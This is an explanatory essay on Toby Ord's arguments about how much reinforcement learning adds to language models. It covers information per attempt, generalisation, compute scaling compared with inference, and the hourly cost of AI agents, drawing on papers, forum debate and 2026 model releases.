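Patel assumed that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation. Raising the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 100% takes five such steps, and during the first four, RL provides less than half a bit of information per attempt. The updates are also erratic, because a batch of attempts may contain no successes, or a single success that shifts the model strongly toward that attempt.

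Patel's comparison isn't quite fair, because its two columns measure different things. One is the surprise when a particular answer turns out to be correct, and the other is an average over success and failure. As a result, above a 50% pass rate, the formulas make pass or fail look more informative than the answer itself, which is impossible, since anyone who knows the answer also knows whether the guess was right. The assumption about computation is also questionable. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls, and for a model that is already good, halving the error rate may be a better unit of progress than multiplying the pass rate. On that scale, RL would spend far longer in the range where it works.

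More importantly, developers pre-train a language model before applying RL, so RL doesn't have to teach it language from scratch. Pre-training raises the model's pass rate on many tasks well above 1%, into what Patel calls the Goldilocks zone, and developers can then make the tasks harder as the model improves. Patel's argument still shows that RL can't get started on a task the model almost never completes.

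### How few bits a model needs

The success of reasoning models is a problem for the view that a shortage of bits limits RL. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the company Thinking Machines, also estimates that RL provides one bit per attempt, and concludes that a developer shouldn't need to change much of a model to train it this way. The researchers froze a model with 8 billion parameters and trained only a small add-on, called an adapter, with 3 million. They used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which could provide at most 320,000 bits. Training the adapter worked as well as training the whole model. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through RL, got at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte, from its 5.3 million attempts.

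In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, on top of a model with about 7.6 billion parameters. The model's average score on six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training every parameter had raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers gave about two thirds of that gain.

Morris and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers token by token. This needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL did to reach the same performance. They suggest that an example answer contains many details irrelevant to solving the problem, and because training doesn't mark which details matter, the model has to store them all. In RL, the details that help tend to appear in the attempts that earn a reward, and the rest average out.

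Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had at first agreed with Ord, gives a similar explanation in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Millidge argues that pre-training provides many bits about the wrong goal, predicting text, while the single bit from RL is about what the developer wants. RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which would be close to impossible in pre-training. In practice, RL also works better than having a model imitate its own successful attempts. The reverse should be true if the number of bits were decisive, since a model learns from every token when it imitates.

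A model can hardly learn mathematics from a 26-byte update, so it must have had nearly all of the ability before RL. Morris and colleagues note that their Qwen models may have been pre-trained on similar problems, and Llama models needed larger updates. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers used only 100 problems to copy the improvement from RL-trained models into small adapters, which matched the originals on two maths tests. They concluded that RL mostly steers a model at a few decision points, using reasoning patterns it already has.

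Millidge accepts this limit. RL can make changes that are a few bits away from what the model already does, but for anything further, developers first have to add suitable examples to the earlier training. If so, RL can produce large gains despite receiving few bits, but those gains depend on what the model learned in pre-training.

### Feedback on every token

The one-bit limit comes from giving a single pass-or-fail reward at the end of an attempt, which RL doesn't require. Susan Zhang, one of several researchers quoted in *sft v rl* (2025), made this objection in the autumn of 2025. If developers reward intermediate steps or individual tokens, the information grows with the length of the attempt. Rishabh Agarwal, also quoted there, pointed out that a rare success should change a model more than a common one. Under the formula above, a success with a one-in-a-million chance carries about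 20 bits, but the average per attempt is still tiny because the other 999,999 attempts reveal almost nothing.

In on-policy distillation, a stronger model provides denser feedback by grading every token of a weaker model's attempt, like a chess coach who comments on each move instead of only noting who won. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* cites results from the developers of Qwen, who began with a model that scored 55% on the AIME. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of chip time, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

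That is a large saving, but it is only tenfold, whereas grading every token of an attempt thousands of tokens long should provide thousands of times as much information. Other work on dense feedback shows the same mismatch, which is a good reason not to read Ord's ratio as a ratio of the computation needed.

Distillation needs a teacher that already has the skill, so it can't by itself extend what the best models can do. But it lets a developer go through the slow discovery of a skill only once. *Motif 3* (2026) describes first training seven specialist models, six of them with RL. A single general model then attempted tasks from all seven fields, and the specialist for each field graded its tokens. This stage didn't use the pass-or-fail rewards. By October 2026, *DIAL-OPD* (2026) could call on-policy distillation a standard component of training.

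*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) used a model as its own teacher. The model wrote a program, and the researchers ran it and showed the model any error message, such as a division by zero on line 73. The model then recalculated how likely it would have been to write each token of the failed program given that message, and training moved its original probabilities towards the new ones. This method scored 48.8% on competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for a strong version of ordinary RL, and matched ordinary RL's final score with a quarter of the attempts. The benefit was greater in larger models, which are better at interpreting feedback.

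*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that earlier versions of self-distillation don't guarantee improvement, and that grading tokens one at a time can miss the later consequences of an early decision. Missing those consequences could matter a lot for agents, whose early decisions may affect hours of work. The paper proposes a version that takes later consequences into account, and proves that this version improves steadily under the paper's assumptions.

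### Deep but narrow skill

RL had worked very well despite providing so little information. Ord's best guess was that the shortage limits the range of skills an agent learns more than how good it gets at each one. DeepMind had used RL to train agents that far surpassed people at Atari games and at Go. But training on one Atari game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another, and the Go agent couldn't play even noughts and crosses.

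In pre-training, by contrast, a model learned thousands of other subjects for every one its developers had in mind, from Ming dynasty politics to Harry Potter fan fiction. When a new model did better on a test, it had usually also improved at many things nobody had tested. Ord expected this to become less true as developers relied more on RL, so that a given gain on a benchmark would mean less progress towards AGI.

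Patel suggested one way RL could produce narrow skill. Suppose a model can solve a programming problem either by reasoning from first principles or by recognising its type and applying a stock solution. If the model tries the stock solution far more often, and both approaches earn the same pass-or-fail reward, RL reinforces the stock solution until the model hardly ever tries anything else. He thought this might be why models that excelled at coding competitions still left obvious bugs in real projects. Andrej Karpathy had complained a month earlier that RL rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the bad ones.

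Models' disappointing performance at booking flights and organising events fits this account. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this performance had lengthened their timeline, because it basically ruled out one plausible route to very fast progress. But it doesn't show that a lack of information was the cause. A model could also fail to book a flight because it misreads web pages or has never practised using them.

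### How far the gains carry over

The evidence from controlled experiments is more mixed than the evidence from the failures of 2025's agents. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) began by comparing 18 public models that others had trained with RL to the same models before RL. After RL, the models scored an average of 2.9 percentage points higher in the fields they had trained on and 3.2 points lower elsewhere. In one extreme case, a coding model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 outside it.

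Because these models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model themselves, one on maths, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy questions. Training on maths helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy questions helped with both maths and code.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for a model with 14 billion parameters. RL on maths alone raised its average on four tests of other reasoning, including science and planning, from about 30% to 51%, and its average on four tests that need little reasoning from 45.7% to 53.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same maths problems lowered the second average to 29% or less, so RL helped more broadly here. But most of RL's 7.5-point gain on those tests came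 from one test of conversational question answering, where the model had started at only 10%. Its score for following instructions rose only from 69.2% to 70%.

A computer can check the answers to nearly all of those tests. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked at open-ended conversation, which has no correct answers. They trained copies of a model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts each. They rewarded some copies for correct answers and others according to scores from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer. The last column below shows how often an AI judge preferred a copy's replies to those of a reference model.

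| Training | Score on a maths test | Win rate in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Maths, reward for correct answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Maths and conversation, reward model | 78.6% | 54.0% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on maths carried over to conversation, but it achieved less than half the win rate of training on conversation directly. A gap remained even for a model that others had trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, from many subjects, which reached only 30.3%. The copy trained only on conversation did about as well at maths as the one trained on maths. Yin and colleagues think the reward model may have learned to recognise good reasoning.

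The most useful finding for timelines is that RL can work without checkable answers. *Writing-Zero* (2025) had already applied it to creative writing, using a model that compares two pieces according to written principles. If developers can train directly on messy tasks, they don't have to wait for skill at maths to spread, but they need good tasks and a trustworthy judge for each kind of work. These experiments tested small models on single replies, so they are weak evidence about jobs that take an agent hours. The evidence therefore counts more against the fastest route to AGI, in which a model trained on maths and code picks up everything else without being trained on it, than against steady progress through training on one kind of work after another.

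## How much more computation reinforcement learning needs for the same gain

Ord's first essay on RL was about how much a model could learn from it in principle. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published a month later in October 2025, examines how much models had gained from it in practice. Ord compared doing more RL training (RL scaling) with using more computation on each answer (inference scaling). He estimated that a developer needs 10,000 times more RL to get the same gain as from 100 times more inference. Scaling RL had still been worthwhile because companies had started with so little of it, but Ord thought that period was nearly over. In a summary for the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Ord (2025) added that this lengthens timelines.

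### Reading OpenAI's charts

OpenAI launched o1 with two graphs of its score on the AIME maths competition. The first plots the score against the computation OpenAI had used for RL, and the second against the computation o1 used to answer. Both show computation on a logarithmic axis that covers a factor of about 100. The points on both graphs lie close to a straight line, which Ord took to be the middle of a longer S-shaped curve.

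A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord judged that the score rises half as steeply with RL, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times more RL compute.

He found support in a graph from OpenAI's launch video for o3, which used another version of the AIME. That graph follows o1 through three orders of magnitude of RL and o3 through a fourth, over which the score rises from about 26% to 88%. Applied strictly, his readings give somewhat smaller numbers than 10,000:

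| Graph | Increase in computation | Score | Points gained per order of magnitude | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 times |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 4,300 times |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 7,400 times |

On the o1 graphs, the inference line is 1.8 times as steep as the RL line, and rounding that ratio to 2 raises the estimate from 4,300 to 10,000. A logistic curve is also a reasonable fit, since scores can't exceed 100%, and fitting one to the same readings gives about 11,000 for o1 and 4,500 for o3. So 10,000 is a reasonable round figure, but small errors in the slopes can change it a lot because the slopes are used in an exponent. If the RL score had risen from 30% to 69%, for example, the estimate would be about 1,200.

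By the same rule, ten times more RL should be worth about three times more inference. Ord checked this by comparing models. OpenAI had used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o3 could match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But this second comparison is a weak check, because Ord didn't know how much RL OpenAI had used for GPT-5 and only observed that another tenfold increase would fit. Peter, a commenter on the EA Forum, later objected that such comparisons mix together changes to the underlying model, changes to its later training and differences in how people tested it.

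Ord thought the poor scaling fitted his earlier point that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training does. That point doesn't fully explain the scaling, though, because a constant penalty, however large, would shift the RL line sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The line becomes less steep only if RL becomes less informative per unit of computation as training goes on. Longer attempts could have that effect. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, the total computation grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many steps.

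### A million times more for one GPT generation

Ord then compared RL with pre-training, using the improvement from one GPT generation as his unit. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Earlier estimates by Andy Jones, from work on board games, and by the research institute Epoch AI suggested that matching 100 times more training takes about 1,000 times more inference. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, matching one GPT generation would take 1,000², or a million, times more RL compute.

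Ord called this an educated guess. It combines a slope from maths scores with an exchange rate that others had worked out in different settings, so errors in either would affect the result. The unrounded slopes would give a factor of about 280,000 or 640,000. If the exchange rate were 300 instead of 1,000, the rounded rule would give 90,000. These differences matter little for Ord's argument, since no company could afford even a 90,000-fold increase.

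RL had nonetheless been a good deal, because it began as a tiny part of the training bill. Let r be the computation spent on RL as a share of pre-training. Ten times more RL then multiplies the total cost of training by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

With pre-training fixed at 1, the total rises like this:

| RL before the increase, as a share of pre-training | Total training before | Total training after ten times more RL | Increase in total |
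|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord used the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. With about 9% more training compute, OpenAI would have got the same improvement as from tripling the number of tokens the model generated, which would have tripled the cost of each use. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the same improvement requires 5.5 times the total training compute, and each further improvement of that size multiplies the total by nearly ten.

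His evidence that companies were near this point came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In July 2025, its launch video for Grok 4 included a bar chart in which RL appeared to use as much computation as pre-training. The chart had no numbers, and Peter thought it showed little except that xAI had used more RL than before. Yarrow Bouchard, another commenter on the EA Forum, replied that rough equality was enough for the argument. If RL already uses half the computation in a training run that fills one of the world's largest data centres, nobody can do a million times more of it.

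xAI had trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. Ord wrote that a GPT generation's worth of improvement through RL would mean replacing each chip with five new data centres of 200,000 chips each, then running them on five years of the world's electricity. He estimated that companies had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his conversion, everything RL had achieved in its own right was worth about one GPT generation, and companies couldn't repeat that gain.

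He guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached equality. That left room for one more jump beyond GPT-5, from another tenfold increase, before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". A month later, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord's version for academic readers, allowed for "another jump or two" from an increase of 10 or 100 times. A hundredfold increase from equality would multiply the total cost by about 50, so it is cheap only for a company that starts well below that point. Ord had ended the October version by writing that developers may have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. In November he softened this to say that they may be losing it.

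### Thin data and better algorithms

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), accepts that more inference is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already do that way. But it recommends caution about the 10,000 figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, Ord had read his slopes from only a few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

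The complaint about the axes is the weakest. Ord's November version reproduces a copy of the o1 graphs on which OpenAI had marked the relative amounts of computation, and those amounts do cover a factor of 100. The shortage of data points is more serious, because they all come from one company's results on one maths competition, and Ord's conclusion extends the line another six orders of magnitude past them.

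Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. In a study of RL by researchers at Meta and several universities, the best method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though the study used far less computation than OpenAI had. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI thought RL had probably improved a good deal since o3, largely through better and more varied tasks.

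Better algorithms could overturn the 10,000 figure in Ord's rule. If they doubled the slope from 16.5 to 33 points per order of magnitude, going from 20% to 80% would take 66 times more RL compute instead of thousands of times more. RL would then scale about as well as inference, and matching a GPT generation would take roughly 1,000 times more RL compute instead of a million. If RL started out using as much compute as pre-training, that increase would still multiply the total compute of a training run by about 500, compared with 100 for a GPT generation through pre-training.

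People disagreed about whether to expect such improvements. MattJ, a commenter on the EA Forum, compared the problem to the Manhattan Project, in which the basic science was known and an enormous effort found engineering solutions. MattJ expected that, with so much money at stake, companies would look for a better method instead of making a bad one a million times bigger. Bouchard thought this was extending a trend after its cause had gone. Somebody might find a much more efficient kind of RL in two years or in twenty, and nobody can tell which from the size of the investment. Bouchard is right that a hope for new ideas isn't a forecast, but algorithms had been improving all along, so assuming that they would now stop improving is also a forecast.

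Epoch AI also pointed out that RL lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. A rule that ten times more RL gives the same gain as three times more inference therefore applies only to tasks where either would work, and the tasks that matter most for timelines are the ones models can't yet do at all.

### Curves that level off

The study Epoch AI cited is the most careful public work on the question. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They set aside 1,000 of the roughly 53,000 problems. After every 100 steps of training, the model made 16 attempts at each of these, and the researchers recorded how often it succeeded. They then fitted the curve

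R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the computation spent on RL and R is the share of attempts that succeed. R₀ is the share at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. At C_mid the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The curves predicted later results well. In the longest run, the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. They named their best combination of methods ScaleRL. All of its components already existed, and the researchers chose them in earlier, mostly shorter runs. They then checked the combination by switching one component at a time back to its original setting and training again for 16,000 hours.

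They also found that different methods approach different ceilings, so a method that looks better in a short run can end up worse in a long one. Some mundane choices moved the ceiling. In one test, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. Most of the other adjustments researchers had argued over changed how quickly a model approached the ceiling but had little effect on its height.

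These curves rise faster than Ord's line but then level off, while his line keeps rising. B was about 2 for the full recipe, so going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/2), or 4, times the computation, compared with 10,000 times on Ord's line. (The two aren't directly comparable, because 80% of the possible gain isn't a score of 80%.) Another fivefold increase takes the model to 99% of the possible gain, and beyond that, more RL on the same problems achieves almost nothing.

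The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training problems, but developers can change both. OpenAI's score kept climbing over four orders of magnitude of computation, so the company was probably raising the ceiling during that time. The biggest improvement in the study came from a larger model, a version of Meta's Llama 4. It passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL computation and had a much higher ceiling. If that holds for the largest models, RL and pre-training complement each other, because more pre-training increases the gain from each hour of RL. The researchers left the exact relationship between the two for future work.

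A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this S-shaped curve with the plain logarithmic one that Ord had assumed. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, because the levelling off appears only late in training, at amounts of RL that most researchers can't afford. Predictions for up to twice the computation used in the fit were highly reliable in maths but less so in coding and planning, which suggests that a millionfold extrapolation should be treated with caution.

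### Whether pre-training had stalled

RL's need for so much computation slows progress only if developers can't go back to scaling pre-training, and Ord believed they couldn't. In February 2025 he cited reports from unnamed employees of AI companies that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly because the companies were short of good text. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, came out that same month and was the obvious example.

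Several commenters on the EA Forum thought he had misread it. Sharmake wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 with about 15 times as much computation as GPT-4. Each earlier generation had used 100 times as much as the one before, so people were expecting a full generation's improvement from a much smaller increase in computation. Peter pointed out that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench. OpenAI may have put its money into RL on smaller models simply because RL was a better investment at the time.

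Ord replied that OpenAI itself seemed disappointed with GPT-4.5, since it barely announced the model, soon withdrew it and never turned it into a reasoning model. He conceded that benchmarks can't settle the matter, because researchers keep replacing the ones that models have mastered. But when GPT-4 came out, people needed entirely new tests to measure what it could do, and he saw nothing like that with GPT-4.5. He added that the scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, not how useful it is. A model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes would keep getting better at prediction without becoming any more capable. GPT-4 had already learned from most of the books ever written, and adding more Reddit comments might not help much.

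Noah Birnbaum cited a more detailed argument that Vladimir Nesov had made before GPT-5 came out. Nesov argued that people were comparing GPT-4.5 with newer models that had probably used about four times as much computation as the original GPT-4, so the difference they saw came from only about three times more computation. He also thought that a lack of suitable hardware had held larger models back. The standard servers had 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, too little to run a very large reasoning model economically, while the servers just coming into use had 13.7 terabytes. He therefore expected larger models to become practical soon, and thought people shouldn't judge them by GPT-4.5.

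Ord answered that he couldn't see what all this added up to. His reading was reasonable on the evidence of October 2025. OpenAI had built a bigger model and then dropped it, which was consistent both with bigger models no longer being worth the money and with this one having come out before the hardware needed to run it.

### RL and larger models in 2026

Little is public about how much RL the leading companies have done since. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported in June 2025 that they still spent far less on RL than on pre-training. In January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) attributed the major gains since June to increases in RL, and said the companies were intent on increasing it further. In February, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported that Scale AI, which supplies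 training data to several large developers, was now mostly working on RL. None of this shows whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has already made the last tenfold increase in RL that was cheap.

Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the maker of the Cursor code editor built this coding model by doing 20 times more RL on the same pre-trained model as before. Post-training then used more computation than pre-training had, which is the point where Ord expected RL to become expensive. Two of the company's later decisions fit his argument. For Composer 2, it first continued pre-training an open model, Kimi K2.5, on data with a lot of code. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, explains that better prediction at this stage led to better results from RL. Then, after doing more RL on the same open model, the company announced in *Composer 2.5* that it was training a much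 larger model from scratch, with ten times the total computation.

A tenfold increase in the RL for one model is also less of a burden on a company than the table above suggests. Epoch AI looked at three AI companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used only a minority of their research and development computation. If the final run uses a fifth, making it 5.5 times bigger raises the company's R&D total by a factor of 1.9, as long as its experiments don't grow as well.

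The most important test of Ord's argument came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model's capabilities had increased so much, Anthropic released it only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, examines the jump on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year. Between Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April, the score rose from about 153 to about 161, which would have taken six months at the old pace. Anthropic estimates that progress sped up by 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on which earlier model the new trend starts from. The title is based on the higher estimate, at which two months bring more than eight months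 of progress at the old pace.

Anthropic credited human research for the gains and kept the details secret. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the newsletter quotes, suspected that the company had scaled up or improved pre-training, and guessed that Mythos Preview had taken around 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Ord had estimated that models from around the time of o3 used about 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training. If both figures are right, Mythos Preview used about 100 times more, the same increase as between one GPT generation and the next. Its performance was far from disappointing. Leaked information also suggested that it belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Opus.

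Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the old trend, which fits this explanation. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that a company gets a one-time gain when it adds a larger size of model, after which each size continues to improve at its usual rate. Pre-training scaling has always provided this kind of one-time gain from size.

Beren Millidge read the same evidence differently in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026). He agreed that the model was probably the next step in pre-training, with 10 to 20 trillion parameters, but thought this step brought only broad, modest gains. He attributed the leap in hacking ability, which got most of the attention, to RL on cyberattacks. Attacks are ideal for RL because there is endless software to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. He had no inside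 information and called his view highly speculative.

Millidge's account challenges a different part of Ord's argument, his later worry about cost. In Millidge's experience, RL can bring huge gains on almost any task a developer chooses, even with small models, and the obstacles are building practice tasks and giving the model enough examples to get started. If that is right, the price of another tenfold increase in computation isn't the main constraint, because a company can spread the same amount of RL over new kinds of work, where the first gains take less computation. These gains are narrower than those from a GPT generation, which supports Ord's earlier worry about breadth.

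We can't tell from the Mythos jump how much each kind of training contributed, but the jump is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies were losing the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. Greenblatt attributes the gain to pre-training, while Millidge attributes it mostly to RL. Progress also hadn't slowed on METR's measure, with time horizons growing about tenfold a year in 2026.

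A larger pre-training run would again let developers scale up RL with little effect on total training compute. Ten times more RL multiplies the total by 5.5 when RL starts out equal to pre-training. If pre-training then grows a hundredfold, the same amount of RL is only 1% of it, as in the first row of the table, and ten times more RL adds just 9% to a much larger total. Developers can repeat this until they can no longer afford larger models, and Nesov's figures give a rough idea of when that might be. He expected the largest training systems of 2028 to 2030 to be 12 to 25 times as powerful as those of 2026. By Ord's measure, in which a factor of 100 makes one GPT generation, that leaves room for a little over half a generation by the end of the decade, before any help from better algorithms or longer training runs.

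## Whether the gains came from letting models think longer, and at what cost

Shortly before comparing the slopes of OpenAI's graphs, Ord asked how much of the progress since o1 came from longer reasoning. Unlike training, longer reasoning has to be paid for every time a model is used. If it accounted for most of the progress, AI might be able to do a job long before anyone could afford to use it for that job.

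### Splitting the gain in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Separating the two sources of improvement requires comparing a reasoning model with the model it was built from, which outsiders can rarely identify. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with different amounts of reasoning, and assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI had published both models' scores and the number of tokens each generated.

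Ord plotted score against tokens, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The results for 3.7 Sonnet lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of points. The older model lay slightly below the line. The vertical gap is the newer model's gain at an equal token count, and the rise along the line from there is its gain from reasoning for longer.

| Test | Gain at equal token count | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
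|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The extra 28 points on MATH took up to 30 times as many tokens, and the 15 points on GPQA Diamond took more than ten times as many. A straight-line fit can't be quite right for scores near 0% or 100%, so Ord also tried S-shaped curves on the mock AIME. The gain at equal token count was still much smaller than the gain from using more tokens.

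If that assumption is wrong and Anthropic also improved the underlying model in other ways, then RL contributed even less than the first column suggests, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion. But the two parts may not be separable. RL taught the model to make good use of a long chain of thought, and the older model might have gained little by writing 30 times as much. So the 28 points needed both RL and longer reasoning. Only 6 points came without a higher running cost, which was enough for Ord's purpose because he cared about that cost.

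Anson Ho and Arden Berg had studied the same pair of models two months earlier, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, and attributed only about half of the gain to longer reasoning. They fitted a curve of test scores against pre-training computation to estimate how much more pre-training the older model would have needed to match the newer one. They found that reasoning models' gains were equivalent to those from roughly ten times more pre-training. With extended thinking switched off, 3.7 Sonnet kept about half of the benefit, which Ho and Berg credited to training.

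But Ho and Berg pointed out that even with extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor. On MATH, Ord's line rises 28 points for 30 times the tokens, or about 5.7 points per doubling, so writing two to three times as much should add 6 to 9 points. Adding the 6 points at equal token count gives 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 35% to 44%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count this extra text as training or as inference.

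Both estimates compare only one model with its successor. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) covers many models from April 2024 to November 2025. It estimates how fast scores rose over time, with and without holding the cost of running the test fixed. Among the models that offered the best value when they came out, holding cost fixed roughly halved the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond. It reduced the rate by only about 15% on the mock AIME and 19% on SWE-bench, although the SWE-bench estimate comes from 13 data points.

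Ord had attributed 92% of the gain on this same mock AIME to longer reasoning. The two results can both be right, because Ord measured what produced one company's jump in scores when it released a model, while Gundlach and colleagues also captured the period afterwards, when cheaper models caught up. On that test, a ten-cent run could match what a one-dollar run had achieved about three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL had made models better at maths and coding without directly making each answer more expensive.

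### The hourly cost of an agent

Even a long answer to a school maths problem costs little, but agents can use millions of tokens on a task. The forecasts with the shortest timelines relied on the growth of agents' time horizons, and in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether spending had driven that growth too. Over the seven years of METR's trend, models had become about 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency had also improved greatly, so the net effect on cost wasn't obvious, and the people Ord asked gave very different guesses.

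Ord defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of having it do a task at its time horizon, divided by the number of hours a person would need for that task. If horizons and costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same, and AI is as competitive with people as it was before. If costs grow faster than horizons, METR's trend becomes less relevant over time to anyone on a budget. Ord compared this to Formula 1, which shows what cars can do but not what is practical to drive.

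Ord had asked METR for the cost of its tests, but total spending turned out to be a poor guide. METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it lets agents work until their success rate stops improving. Sometimes it stops soon after that point, and sometimes it spends many times more than necessary. Ord instead used a chart from METR's report on GPT-5, which shows the time horizon each model reaches at different limits on spending per task. The chart also has a line for people, who cost at least $120 an hour and about eight times as much for a task that is eight times as long.

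Let C be the limit and h(C) the horizon a model reaches with it. The hourly cost is then

C / h(C)

Ord marked two points on each model's curve. The sweet spot is where the hourly cost is lowest. Spending 1% more raises the horizon by more than 1% before that point and by less than 1% after it. At the saturation point, raising the horizon by 1% takes 10% more spending. Ord admitted that the 10% figure was somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matched where the curves appeared to flatten.

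At their sweet spots, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40. Costs rose steeply after that, reaching $13 an hour for Grok 4 by the time its curve flattened. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour, the same as a person, for two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. At that rate, a task of that length costs $525 and o3 fails half the time, while a person would do it for $180.

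Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, extrapolating METR's trend gives the date when AI can first do a task, but at an impractical price. Practical use would come later, and the delay would keep growing.

Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than those from Anthropic and xAI. METR didn't yet have proper prices for the OpenAI models and had estimated their costs from those of o1, so he warned that the true costs could be several times lower and cautioned against relying too heavily on the comparison with human wages. A later METR chart, which counted tokens instead of dollars, showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. Some of the curves also jumped at the end because some agents didn't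 answer until their budget had almost run out. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum in February 2026, Ord described the result more cautiously, as "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

### Larger tasks and larger bills

That same month, Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that people were confusing two reasons for the rising cost of running agents. A given task may cost more than it used to, or agents may now be doing bigger tasks.

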